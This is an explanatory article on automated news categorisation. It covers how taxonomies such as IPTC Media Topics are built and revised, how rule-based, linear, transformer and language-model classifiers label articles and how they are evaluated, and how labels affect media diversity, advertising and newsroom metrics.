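# Automated news categorisation and its effects on media diversity and editorial practice

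## What automated news categorisation is and where the labels go

Automated news categorisation is the use of software to assign news articles to topics such as politics, health or sport. Publishers use it to fill the sections of a website and to keep an archive searchable. Aggregators such as Google News and Apple News, which gather articles from many publishers, use it to sort them. Advertising firms use it to choose which pages will carry a client's advertisements. Newspaper librarians did this work by hand long before computers could, and people at some news organisations still check the software's labels.

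A *category label* is the topic that a person or a program assigns to an article. Labels come from a *taxonomy*, a fixed list of categories, often arranged in levels, with "hospital" under "health". Whoever writes the list decides which topics get their own category. In the mid-1990s, the news agency Reuters had three codes for changes in corporate ownership and one for all of science and technology. Lewis, Yang and colleagues explain in *RCV1* (2004) that the code set followed the interests of Reuters' business customers.

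A *classifier* is a program that reads an article and assigns labels to it. In *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani describes this task as a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether each article belongs in each category. A single-label scheme assigns each article exactly one category, while a multi-label scheme allows any number, including none. Sebastiani's example of a hard case is a report on Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie, which an expert might reasonably file under politics, jazz, both or neither.

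An article about nurses and doctors at a public hospital striking over the government's pay policy could be labelled health, labour or politics. Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, wrote short descriptions of 17 broad news topics for people and a language model to use when labelling articles. Health includes hospitals and medical staff, labour includes wages and unions, and politics includes public employees and government policies. The strike fits all three descriptions, but the scheme allowed only one label per article. The news industry's shared taxonomy, IPTC Media Topics, also doesn't settle which topic to choose. IPTC (2026) lists hospitals, medical staff and government health care under health and keeps labour as a separate top-level topic, while IPTC's *labour strike* (2009) entry covers any group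 of employees who agree to stop work.

### Categorising, ranking and grouping

Ranking, which determines how high the strike report appears on a screen, can matter more than categorising it by subject. In eye-tracking studies of social media feeds, the UK communications regulator Ofcom found that people were about 4.5 times more likely to view news items at the top than items at the bottom, and seven times more likely to remember them.

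A *recommender* is a system that chooses or orders articles for a reader, often from past clicks. It may rely heavily on category labels, use them as one input among many, or not use them at all. It can work without labels by finding people who opened the same articles as the reader and offering the other articles they opened. A monotonous feed is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the classifier is at fault. Some automated selections are the same for many readers. Google says that algorithms pick the subjects in the "Headlines" section of Google News, and that everyone with the same language and region gets the same subjects. The "For you" section varies with a reader's settings and past activity.

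In *clustering*, a program compares articles and groups similar ones without a preset list of categories. In the related method of *topic modelling*, the program finds sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each article as a mixture of those sets. Both methods produce unnamed groups, and someone has to examine them and decide what they are. The strike report would probably be grouped with other reports of the same walkout. Google News does something similar in "Full coverage", which Google says offers context and additional perspectives on a story. Sebastiani warns that researchers have used "automatic text classification" for both categorising and clustering. The confusion has practical consequences, because a "topic" from a taxonomy might cover all of health, while one from a clustering program might cover one week at one hospital.

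### What the label changes

In *Tagging tool at The New York Times*, Parrucci, the senior taxonomist who maintains the paper's list of labels, says they are used for collections of articles, topic alerts, site search, recommendations, tracking newsroom coverage, the archive, advertising and syndication. The strike report shows that a single label can have a large effect.

On the publisher's own site, a health label puts the report beside a piece on vaccines, where people looking for medical news will find it. A politics label puts it in a section where it competes with the day's disputes in parliament and may be off the page by noon. If the report is labelled as labour news and the site has no labour section, the publisher has to put it in business or keep it on the home page until newer stories push it down.

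An aggregator makes the choice again for readers who never visit that site. According to Ofcom, six in ten UK adults get news through an *online intermediary*, meaning a search engine, social platform or aggregator. *Categorising News Aggregator Services* (Bruns, 2017), a set of notes on a conference talk by the researcher Concha Edo, describes a study of some 30 aggregators. All of them sorted news into themes and topics, and only 23% employed journalists to help select it. An aggregator with its own classifier can label a story differently from the publisher, so the report might appear on the newspaper's politics page and in the aggregator's health tab.

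If a personalised feed counts past clicks by topic, a health label sends the report to people who have opened many health stories. When one of them opens it, the system records another health click, even if the reader was interested in the pay dispute. The label therefore affects both who sees the report and what the feed later shows that reader.

Labels also affect advertising revenue. A health insurer may pay extra to appear beside health stories, while an airline may have told its agency to keep its advertisements away from politics and industrial disputes. To apply restrictions like the airline's, software divides pages into those an advertiser will and will not appear beside, which the trade calls *brand-safety classification*. The same article could therefore earn more if it is labelled health than if it is labelled politics.

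The label also determines which topic gets credit for an article's readers in the newsroom's traffic report. Suppose 40,000 people open the article. If strikes are always labelled health or politics, those readers never appear in the labour row, and an editor looking at the year's figures could conclude that nobody wants labour news. In the archive, a historian who filters for labour disputes in 2040 will miss a report that carries only a health label. Full-text search can still find it, but only if the historian guesses the words the reporter used.

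The article about the hospital strike could be given all three labels, since Reuters and the *Times* both let an article carry several. Extra labels take almost no effort in a database, but they took a great deal on paper. Untapped Cities quotes a keeper of the *Times* clippings library, known as the morgue, who remembers taking 36 copies of the paper every day because a single article had to go into so many drawers. Some destinations still have room for only one label. A web page may have one main section, and a traffic report that credits the same readers to three desks will count them three times. Parrucci's team also tells staff to label the focus of an article and not everything it mentions, so staff would still have to decide what the focus of the hospital strike article is.

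### From clippings to language models

Newspapers had indexing staff more than a century ago. Lindner, librarian of the *New York Herald*, gave one chapter of *Newspaper Library Manual* (1912) to the indexing department and another to index subjects. Research on automatic text categorisation began in the early 1960s, but until the late 1980s, according to Sebastiani, most systems in practical use ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. *A News Story Categorization System* (Hayes, Knecht and Cellio, 1988) described a pilot for six topics, including war, bonds and shipping. The program counted words and phrases that suggested a topic, proposed the topic if the count passed a threshold, and then used further rules to catch false alarms, such as a story that mentioned battles but also used tennis vocabulary. It still made mistakes, including one on a story about labour negotiations in the car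 industry that used phrases such as "ready to go to war". On 500 new stories, the program found 93% of the labels it should have assigned, and 93% of the labels it did assign were correct. Those figures follow a review that counted debatable cases in the system's favour. Before the review, the averages were about 84% and 72%.

Reuters was using a descendant of that system by the mid-1990s. Lewis and colleagues report that the company at one point employed 90 people to handle the coding of 5.5 million English-language stories a year. Rose, Stevenson and Whitehead, who all worked for Reuters, report in *The Reuters Corpus Volume 1* that in 1997 editors changed the codes on 66% of the stories that had gone straight from the program to final review. They say Reuters gave up on the approach because new rules needed specialist knowledge and because the program gave no measure of its confidence,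 so editors could not concentrate on the doubtful cases. Reuters moved to statistical classifiers, which learn the features of each category from articles that people have already labelled. The *Times* kept its rules, with software suggesting labels and newsroom staff choosing among them. In favour of this approach, Parrucci argues that a taxonomist can write a rule for a breaking story before there are enough articles for a program to learn from.

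Language models removed much of the need for those hand-labelled examples. In 2024, Kuzman and Ljubešić gave OpenAI's GPT-4o their topic descriptions and had it label 29,000 articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian, which took about six hours and cost about €230. On these broad topics, the model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Two people labelling the same articles scored 0.728 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the model scored 0.693 with one of them and 0.752 with the other. Because running GPT-4o over millions of articles a day would take too much computing power, they used its labels to train a smaller classifier, which did about as well.

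### Diversity of what, and where

Anyone who claims that sorting makes the news narrower needs to specify what has narrowed. *Outlet diversity* is the number of publishers a set of articles comes from. *Topic diversity* is how many topics the set covers and how evenly. *Viewpoint diversity* is the range of opinions in it. Someone who reads about a hospital strike in five newspapers has high outlet diversity but low topic diversity, and if all five papers side with the government, low viewpoint diversity as well.

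These measures can move in opposite directions. Ofcom's *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025) draws on the browsing of about 8,500 UK internet users over a month in autumn 2021. People who relied more on online intermediaries visited more outlets, but the news they read covered less diverse topics. Ofcom stresses that this is an association and does not prove that the intermediaries caused it. The finding still shows why counting outlets cannot settle a question about topics. Most earlier research counted outlets or measured political leaning.

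A topic's share of the news also depends on where it is measured. *Supply* is what publishers put out, *exposure* is what a reader is shown, and *consumption* is what the reader opens. For example, a publisher releases 100 articles in a day, eight of them about labour. A reader's feed shows 20 of the 100, one about labour, and the reader opens five, none about labour. The fall from 8% to 5% happened during selection and ranking. The labels may have contributed, though with numbers this small it could also be chance. The fall from 5% to zero came from the reader's choices, though the labour article's position in the feed may have influenced them.

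Few data sets cover all of this. Ofcom's researchers could see which headlines people had viewed in a browser, but not what social platforms and aggregators had shown them, so the lower topic diversity they found could have come from the feed or from people's own choices. Researchers tend to write "exposure diversity" even when their data cover only what people opened, which hides this problem.

### Narrowing and distortion

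One worry is that automated sorting narrows the range of news readers see. Labels make it easy to show a fourth politics story to someone who has opened three, and a platform that earns its money from attention has a reason to do so. They also make it just as easy to notice that a reader has seen no labour news for a month and to add some. How the labels are used depends largely on what the operator wants. Thurman, Lewis and Kunert (2019), in *Algorithms, Automation, and News*, summarise a study by Balázs Bodó of twelve European "quality" news outlets. Bodó argues that platforms personalise to hold attention they can sell to advertisers, whereas these publishers wanted to sell subscriptions or justify public subsidy, and often used personalisation to build interest in hard news.

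The other worry is distortion, in which sorting misfiles some stories or lowers their value even when the overall range of stories stays wide. A classifier that puts every hospital strike under health makes labour coverage look scarcer than it is. If a strike report is labelled politics, an advertiser that avoids politics reduces the report's revenue without anyone having read it. Neither effect necessarily makes any reader's feed less varied, and a recommender could still narrow feeds using labels from a classifier that made no mistakes. Distortion is also harder to measure than narrowing, because calling a story misfiled assumes it has one correct section, and two careful editors could reasonably put the strike report in different ones.

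## Choosing the categories

Before software can label the hospital strike report, someone has to decide which labels exist. A publisher can write its own list or borrow one. It can use a handful of broad categories or labels as specific as single industries and diseases, and it can allow one label per article or several. It also has to decide who may change the list, since subjects that nobody planned for keep appearing in the news.

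### Writing a list or borrowing one

A publisher's existing sections are the obvious starting point, but they often aren't topics. *Benchmarking Multilabel Topic Classification in the Kyrgyz Language* (2023) describes this problem at the news site 24.kg, where one section was "English" and others mixed several subjects. The researchers tried a standard advertising taxonomy, found it too broad for news, and wrote 20 labels of their own.

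When the sections of many publishers are combined, small sections tend to lose their own category. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) read the section names in the web addresses of 87,637 articles from 13 French outlets. To become a category, a subject had to appear at ten or more outlets and make up at least 3.5% of the articles. Seven subjects qualified: society, culture and leisure, international news, domestic politics, sport, the economy, and science and technology. Ten outlets had an environment section, but environment made up only 2.2% of the articles, and health made up 1.2%. Sobhy merged both into society, and notes that a 2% threshold would have kept environment as a category. Researchers therefore can't use the seven categories to measure whether French outlets neglect the environment, because the outlets published too little under that heading for it to become a category.

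The main alternative is Media Topics, a free list from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), whose members are news agencies, publishers and technology suppliers. According to IPTC's *NewsCodes* page, the Swedish agency TT and the Norwegian agency NTB use it to share content with their customers, while Ritzau in Denmark and the ABC in Australia use it as a core and add their own terms. IPTC gives the example of a publisher specialising in animal stories, which would find only the term "animal" in the shared list but could add narrower terms such as "lion" beneath it, using its own codes. A publisher that prefers to keep its existing list can map each term to the nearest Media Topic and record whether the match is exact or close.

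An organisation that adopts the shared list outright loses some detail. Medianet, which runs a database for finding journalists and outlets by subject, replaced its own subjects with Media Topics and merged "herbs and spices" into "food industry". Someone looking for a writer on spices now has to pick one from everyone who covers food companies.

### Inside IPTC Media Topics

The list has 17 top-level topics:

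- arts, culture, entertainment and media
- conflict, war and peace
- crime, law and justice
- disaster, accident and emergency incident
- economy, business and finance
- education
- environment
- health
- human interest
- labour
- lifestyle and leisure
- politics and government
- religion
- science and technology
- society
- sport
- weather

Below these, the list goes down as far as a fifth level. In IPTC's *Media Topic* vocabulary, "classical music" is a fifth-level term, under "arts, culture, entertainment and media", "arts and entertainment", "music" and "musical genre". The *Media Topics* page gives a total of over 1,200 terms, although a 2023 overhaul left exactly 1,100. The larger figure may include some retired terms, which IPTC never deletes.

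IPTC carried the 17 top-level topics over from its older Subject Codes, which had about 1,400 terms on three levels. When it planned the replacement in 2007, IPTC wanted more levels but no more than 800 terms outside sport, so that a journalist could scan the whole list and quickly pick the right terms. A fine list can separate a story about hospital pay from one about hospital hygiene, but only if the person labelling knows both terms exist or the program includes them. Broad categories are quicker to learn, but labellers still often disagree about where one ends.

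Anyone can propose a change, and IPTC's NewsCodes Working Group decides. Member organisations' representatives can raise requests at its meetings every two weeks, while outsiders can use a form or a public mailing list. The group asks whether a proposed term would keep the level of detail roughly even across the list, and whether members are likely to cover the subject regularly or seasonally. It checks that no existing term, or combination of terms, already covers the subject. It also looks for the subject in general taxonomies such as Wikidata, and prefers to leave out anything that belongs in a specialist one, such as the medical profession's list of subject headings.

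The coverage test ties the list to what a particular group of organisations already publishes. IPTC credits its guidelines to people from companies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP), the Associated Press, Bloomberg, *The New York Times* and TT. IPTC wants labels that make sense in any country, yet its music genres have included "dance band music", which it defines as a Swedish genre, since 2019. TT's part in the group may explain this, and an equally popular genre from somewhere without a member agency would be harder to add.

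Software could also help redesign such lists. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026) presents a method in which a language model rearranges a human-made taxonomy to make its categories easier to tell apart, which improves a classifier's results. News editors would need to be able to veto such changes, because a newsroom may have good reasons to keep labour and politics separate even though they are easy to confuse in stories about public-sector strikes.

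### What a revision changes

In early 2023, IPTC made what it called the biggest change to its vocabularies in years (IPTC, 2023). After more than six months of work, mostly on economy, business and finance, it added 9 terms, retired 60 and modified 120. It kept "agriculture" but dropped "arable farming" and "livestock farming", along with "buy recommendation" and "sell recommendation". The new terms included "podcast" and "diversity, equity and inclusion". These are editorial judgements about which distinctions are worth a journalist's time, and a farming newspaper would surely have kept separate categories for crops and livestock.

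Mergers are fairly easy to handle in an archive. IPTC (2025) retired "global warming" in favour of "climate change" and "population growth" in favour of "population and census". A program can convert the old labels in seconds, but afterwards nobody can find the population-growth stories without searching the text. Splits are harder because no program can choose the new term from the old label alone. When IPTC retired "water" in the third quarter of 2025, it told users to choose "water supply", "ocean", "river" or another specific term, so a person or a classifier has to go back to each article.

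Some changes move stories from one top-level topic to another. "Energy resources" was an environment term until IPTC retired it in 2025 and told users to pick a term from the business branch instead. A report on a country's gas reserves would have counted as environment news in early 2025 and as business news a year later. On a chart of topic shares, environment coverage would appear to have fallen even if the publisher had run the same stories.

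Renaming a category can have a similar effect without leaving a trace in the data. In the second quarter of 2025, IPTC renamed "mankind" as "demographic group". It posted no news item at the time and listed the change in a summary with the next release. IPTC has a rule against changing what a term means or reusing its code, so old and new articles carry the same code. But people choose labels by their names. An editor might well have chosen "mankind" for a story about early humans but would hardly choose "demographic group", which better suits a story about pensioners. The same code may therefore cover different kinds of stories before and after the change.

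IPTC generally releases updates every two to three months, but the pace varies. As of September 2026, the latest was the second-quarter release, published in July, which added one Media Topic and modified one. IPTC says this was the first update since October 2025 and that the group is still working on a large revision of the sports terms. Users don't have to adopt a release when it comes out, so two publishers that both use Media Topics can have different lists. To compare articles from 2020 with articles from 2026, a publisher has to stay on the old version or relabel the old articles.

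### Ten headlines on two lists

The table shows how ten invented headlines might be sorted into five categories (politics, business, society, culture and sport) and into IPTC's 17 top-level topics, some of whose names are abbreviated. If the publisher allows only one label, the article keeps the first one in the cell. Other editors would choose some of these labels differently.

| Headline | Five categories | IPTC's 17 topics |
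|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff strike over government pay policy | society; politics | labour; health; politics |
| Rich countries fall short on climate loans to poorer ones | business; politics | economy; environment; politics |
| Migrant fruit pickers sue farm over unpaid wages | society; business | labour; crime and law; society |
| Central bank holds interest rates | business | economy |
| Parliament lowers voting age to 16 | politics | politics |
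| Flood drives 3,000 people from their homes | society | disaster; weather |
| Measles spreads through city's primary schools | society | health; education |
| Bishops vote to ordain women | society | religion |
| Museum returns looted bronzes to Nigeria | culture; politics | arts; politics |
| Striker banned for betting on matches | sport | sport |

If each story gets one label from the short list, half the stories are labelled "society". The stories about the hospital strike, the fruit pickers, the flood, the measles outbreak and the bishops all get this label, so a reader who wants labour news has no category to check. The 17 topics divide those five stories among labour, disaster, health and religion.

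The longer list doesn't solve the problem with the climate-finance story, which is grouped with interest rates under business on the short list and under economy on the long one. With one label per article, the environment category is empty on a day when the publisher ran a story about climate change. Moving the story to environment would fix that, but a reader following development finance would then miss it.

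The longer list suits the story about the fruit pickers better because it includes labour. But none of its 17 topics is migration, so even with three labels, the fact that the pickers are migrants falls under society, which also covers many other subjects. Only a term from a lower level would identify the story as being about migration.

Allowing several labels per article raises the total number of labels from 10 to 14 on the short list and to 19 on the long one. The number of politics stories rises from one to four on both. Depending on the labelling rule, an editor could truthfully report that one tenth or four tenths of the day's articles were about politics. Topic shares are therefore comparable only between sets of articles labelled under the same rule. The size of the categories also affects diversity scores.

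News agencies and researchers tend to use the shared list differently. At AFP, each article's author gives it at least one IPTC code, according to *Searching News Articles Using an Event Knowledge Graph Leveraged by Wikidata* (2019). *TakeLab Retriever* (2024), a search engine for Croatian news, uses a classifier to assign one or more of 17 topics to each of over ten million articles. Kuzman and Ljubešić allowed only one topic per article, as did *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which also added an "Obituary" label to the 17 topics. IPTC keeps obituaries in a separate list of genres, because an obituary is a kind of article that can be about any subject. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which covers web pages in general, uses one main label and an optional second.

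Assigning one label per article is useful for research because the categories' shares add up to 100%, but it fits Media Topics badly. IPTC's criteria rule out a new term if a combination of existing terms already covers the subject. IPTC would probably reject "climate finance", for example, because an editor can apply the existing terms "climate change" and "foreign aid" together. If each article gets only one of these labels, the label can't show that a story is about climate finance.

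### Do categories shape the news?

Critics of fixed lists can argue that categories influence what people count as news on a subject. If stories about climate loans are always filed under business, readers of the environment page and the editor who plans it come to think of environment news as wildlife and pollution. Neglected subjects are also likely to stay hidden, because a subject that IPTC's members rarely cover fails the coverage test and gets no term. Nobody can then use the list to show how rarely they cover it.

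There is good evidence that category lists follow the interests of the people who make them. Examples include the Reuters codes written for business customers, IPTC's coverage test and Sobhy's 3.5% threshold. The further claim, that the list then changes what journalists report, is mostly untested. No study seems to have measured whether a newsroom covers a subject more or less after a list adds or drops its category. IPTC's overhaul would make such a study possible. A researcher could search the full text of stories that several agencies published before and after adopting the new list, looking for the subjects of the 60 retired terms.

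One argument for a shared list of categories is that it makes coverage easier to find and compare. Until 2025, two editors could file the same story under "global warming" and "climate change", and a search for one term would miss the story filed under the other. A shared code also works across languages, so a search in Norwegian can turn up a story in Arabic.

Iskakov, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared IPTC Topic Space for Comparable Topic Modelling*, provide some evidence that shared categories make sources comparable. A program that finds topics separately in *The New York Times* and on Twitter produces two sets of groups with no common basis for comparison. The researchers matched each group to the closest of 94 second-level IPTC topics, then combined these into the 17 top-level ones to get monthly topic shares for both sources on the same scale. They judged the matching mainly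 by how many documents it could place and how consistently, not against human labels, so the study is better evidence that the comparison is possible than that it is accurate. They also concede that the 17 topics compress what people say on Twitter and are poorly suited to showing how a story is framed.

Iskakov and colleagues add that the method works with any list agreed on in advance, not just IPTC's. Their work therefore supports having a shared taxonomy, but not IPTC's particular choice of categories, which can matter a good deal. When Sobhy ran Kuzman and Ljubešić's classifier on the French articles, it labelled 9.3% of them "conflict, war and peace", which made war the third most common topic. Sobhy's own list has no such category, so those stories fall under international news or politics. A researcher could use either list to compare *Le Monde* with *Le Figaro*, but only IPTC's would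 show how much of each paper was about war.

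## Building the classifier and checking its errors

Once the categories exist, a publisher needs a program that can apply them. The methods differ mainly in where the program's criteria for each category come from. An expert can write rules, people can label examples to train the program, or a large language model can categorise articles using what it already learned from other text.

### From article to label

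A rule-based program checks each article against conditions that a person has written. A rule might label an article "labour" when "strike" appears within ten words of "union", "pay" or "walkout", unless the article also mentions an "air strike". The hospital strike report gets the label, and anyone who reads the rule can see why. The rule misses a report that nurses "walked off the wards", and it will keep missing similar reports until someone adds the phrase.

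A *linear model* learns from labelled articles which words count for and against each category. The program first counts the words in an article. It then usually gives more weight to rarer words, such as "nurses", than to common ones, such as "government", often with a method called TF-IDF. A simple version divides the total number of training articles by the number that contain the word, takes the logarithm of the result, and multiplies it by the word's count in the article. Suppose the strike report uses "nurses" six times, and 100 of 10,000 training articles contain the word. Dividing 10,000 by 100 gives 100, whose base-10 logarithm is 2, so "nurses" gets a value of 12. "Government" also appears six times, but 4,000 of the training articles contain it, so its value is only 2.4. "Strike" appears five times in the report and in 500 training articles, so its value is 6.5.

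For each category, the model then multiplies each value by that category's weight for it and adds up the results. The weights below are invented, and a real model would use thousands of words.

| Word | Value in the article | Health weight | Labour weight | Politics weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurses | 12.0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| strike | 6.5 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| government | 2.4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
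| **Total score** | | **2.1** | **2.3** | **1.3** |

A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 47% for labour, 37% for health and 17% for politics. One more mention of "nurses" would have made it a health story. In a multi-label scheme, the program would make a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, and the report might be labelled both labour and health. Word order makes no difference to a model that counts single words. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider simple word-count models a good choice where they work reliably, because they are easy to explain. They also warn that treating words as independent ignores much of how language works.

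A *transformer* takes word order into account. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of several hundred numbers. Layer by layer, it adjusts each list according to the other tokens, so "strike" near "nurses" gets different numbers from "strike" near "drone". Developers first train the model on a large amount of unlabelled text, about 138 gigabytes for the French model CamemBERT. In *fine-tuning*, they add a final layer that gives each category a score, feed in labelled articles, and adjust the model's weights to reduce its errors. Sobhy fine-tuned CamemBERT on 61,345 French articles using a single graphics processor. The version Sobhy used takes in at most 512 tokens, so if a strike report mentions pay only in its last paragraph, the pay dispute may have no effect on the label.

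A prompted language model needs no labelled articles. The publisher sends it the text, instructions and a list of categories, and it returns a label. Kuzman and Ljubešić gave GPT-4o their 17 topic descriptions, asked for the number of one topic, and told it to answer "even if you are not sure". The publisher can instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each topic. In *Climate Change in the European Political Debate* (2026), a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, does this for five topics. A social media post can therefore get several labels or none, but each post needs five answers. Language models can also help draft the categories. In *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (Kubli, 2025), a model proposes categories, experts merge or discard some, and the model then assigns the resulting categories.

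*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested Laya and Jev, two programs of a newer type called "typed decision models". Each takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for every option in one pass, without writing any text. The options can change from one article to the next, so adding a category doesn't require retraining.

The last method is the one Kuzman and Ljubešić used, in which developers fine-tune a small transformer on a large language model's labels.

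### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 articles, 100 of which are about health. It marks 90 as health and gets 70 of those right. *Precision* is the share of its health labels that are correct: 70 out of 90, or 0.78. *Recall* is the share of the real health articles that it found: 70 out of 100, or 0.70. The *F1 score* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.74

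F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A program that labelled all 1,000 articles as health would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 score would be 0.18.

Which error matters more depends on the use. A reader who has set up a health alert won't be alerted to the 30 health articles the classifier missed, while an advertiser that pays extra for health pages has its ads placed on 20 pages about other subjects. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal either problem. The classifier correctly decides whether an article is about health in 950 of 1,000 cases, or 95%, but a program that never used the health label would still be right 90% of the time.

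To measure a classifier's performance across all categories, researchers usually report *macro-F1*, the average of the categories' F1 scores. Weather then counts as much as politics, even if the publisher runs twenty times as many politics stories. *Micro-F1* pools all the articles before calculating the score, so common categories affect it more. When each article has exactly one label, micro-F1 is the same as accuracy.

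All these measures treat a person's label as the truth. To find out how far that is justified, researchers have two people label the same articles and calculate *Krippendorff's alpha*:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Say two people sort 100 articles into health and everything else. They both choose health for 15 articles, both choose "other" for 75, and disagree on 10. The observed disagreement is 0.10. If their 200 labels were shuffled at random, about 32% of pairs would disagree, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. Their 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most articles are plainly not about health, so many labels would match by chance. Chance agreement is rarer with more categories. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, two people sorted 100 articles into the 17 IPTC topics and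 some extra labels. They agreed on 87%, which gave 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. Neither figure shows how often the language model that labelled the full collection was right.

### A small model trained on GPT-4o's labels

Kuzman and Ljubešić used GPT-4o to label news articles because there was no reliable hand-labelled set using the current IPTC topics. They took texts from large web collections, used another classifier to pick out the news, and cut each article to its first 512 words. GPT-4o labelled 29,000 articles for €230, and they used most of these to train XLM-RoBERTa, an open transformer already trained on text in 100 languages.

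For the test, one person labelled 1,129 articles, and a second person labelled 339 of the same articles. Agreement between them, measured by alpha, was 0.728, above the 0.667 that researchers commonly accept as a minimum. When the first person labelled the 339 articles again, alpha between the old and new labels was 0.796. GPT-4o was more consistent, with an alpha of 0.934 against itself. That consistency is useful, but it doesn't rule out GPT-4o repeating the same mistakes.

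GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.731 against the first annotator's labels, and the best small model, trained on 15,000 articles, scored 0.746. This difference is not meaningful, because averages over several training runs put the two models within a point of each other. A small model trained on only 1,000 articles came within about four points of GPT-4o. At the price the researchers paid, labelling that many articles would cost about €8.

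The average hides large differences between topics. The small model's F1 score was 0.94 for weather and above 0.89 for sport and religion. Weather made up less than 1% of the training articles but was still easy to classify, probably because forecasts and storm warnings use words that rarely appear in other news. Annotators also agreed closely on weather and sport, with alphas above 0.90.

Economy, lifestyle and human interest scored only between 0.59 and 0.62. The model often labelled economy stories about sales of technology products as science and technology, and those about electricity infrastructure as environment. It confused human interest with arts and entertainment because both cover celebrities, and lifestyle overlaps with both. The two people and GPT-4o also disagreed about economy, with an average alpha of 0.43. More training articles won't help much if careful readers can't agree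 on the label. Kuzman and Ljubešić suggest using narrower labels from lower levels of the IPTC list, though a classifier would then have far more labels to choose from.

The researchers removed 70 texts, mostly because they had no clear topic. This made the test easier than daily use, where a publisher's classifier has to deal with every article that comes in. They also chose roughly equal numbers of articles for each topic, so the scores don't measure how many errors the classifier would make on an ordinary day's news.

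### Newer results and the choice of method

The GPT-4o scores date from 2024, but fine-tuning is still worthwhile now that newer models exist. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on several tasks. The small fine-tuned models beat most of them at topic classification, and GPT-5 did not always beat GPT-4o. A small DeepSeek model gave 8% of the news articles labels that weren't on the list. A fine-tuned classifier can't make that mistake, because it only scores a fixed set of categories.

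Sobhy (2026) tested classifiers on 2,100 articles from four French outlets that were not in the training data. CamemBERT labelled 79.9% correctly, ahead of three prompted models: Llama 3.3 (77.8%), Mistral Small 3.2 (77.2%) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B (75.3%). Adding labelled examples to the prompts didn't help. Llama was better than CamemBERT at politics and international news, but much worse at society and the economy, where outlets categorise articles differently.

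*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found a wider gap on AG News, a standard set of English news articles with four topics. The best fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.946, while the best scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were 0.914 and 0.897. The fine-tuned models were trained on 120,000 articles from the same collection, whereas the language models were given a few examples at most.

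Large models can classify better than small ones when both are fine-tuned. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, 2025) found that across 22 data sets, fine-tuned large models beat small transformers by 1.9% on average and older methods such as linear models by 7.1%. Learning from a publisher's own labels therefore seems to matter more than model size. None of these comparisons includes the strongest language models of late 2026, which may do better with a prompt alone.

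Cost may decide the choice of model for a publisher with many articles. At January 2026 prices, Valdes Gonzalez estimated that labelling a million AG News articles would cost $6 to $10 with a small transformer and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted model. A typical answer took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds from the small models and 0.3 to 1.4 seconds from the large ones, and the slowest 1% of Claude's answers took more than four seconds. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues timed GPT-5 at 5.5 seconds per parliamentary speech and a small classifier at 0.02 seconds. At those speeds, GPT-5 would take about 64 days to label a million texts one at a time and the small classifier would take under six hours, although a publisher could run many requests at once. The typed decision models may narrow the price gap, since Brom and Weigang paid $0.30 for about 17,000 answers from Jev.

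Linear models need even less computing power and can be only slightly less accurate. With the full text, Sobhy's linear model had a macro-F1 of 0.812, against 0.847 for CamemBERT. With headlines alone, which may be all an aggregator gets from a paywalled site, the scores fell to 0.721 and 0.794. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), a linear model was the most accurate of the models tested, and energy use for the same task varied between models by a factor of more than a million. However, the linear models, unlike the language models, had training examples for the task.

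| Method | What it needs | Running cost | To change a category | To explain a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | An expert's time | Very low | Edit the rule | Show the rule |
| Linear model | Labelled articles | Very low | Relabel and retrain | List the words with the largest weights |
| Fine-tuned transformer | Labelled articles | Low | Relabel and retrain | Estimate which words mattered |
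| Prompted language model | Category descriptions | High | Edit the prompt | Ask for a reason, which may not be the real one |
| Small model trained on a large model's labels | Category descriptions and a hand-labelled test | Low | Relabel by machine and retrain | Estimate which words mattered |

A publisher that runs its own model also decides when to change it. It can keep the old version to reproduce last year's labels, or go back to it if an update performs worse. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a company selling access to a language model can alter the model without the customer's involvement. A newsroom that tracks its topic shares from year to year could mistake the effect of such an alteration for a change in the news.

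Sobhy used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributes to a transformer's prediction, to find the most influential words for each category. For sport they included "football" and "match", and for the economy they included "euros" and "sncf", the name of the French state railway. The influence of "sncf" suggests how a story about a rail strike could end up under economy.

### When the news changes

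A classifier learns from past articles, and *drift* is the accuracy it loses as the news comes to differ from them. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) distinguish three possible causes. The texts themselves can change, as when a new virus gets a name that no training article contains. The mix of topics can change, as it does during an election. The correct label for the same text can also change, as it did when IPTC moved "energy resources" from environment to business in 2025. A classifier trained before the move would still label articles about gas reserves as environment news, even though it recognised the topic as well as before.

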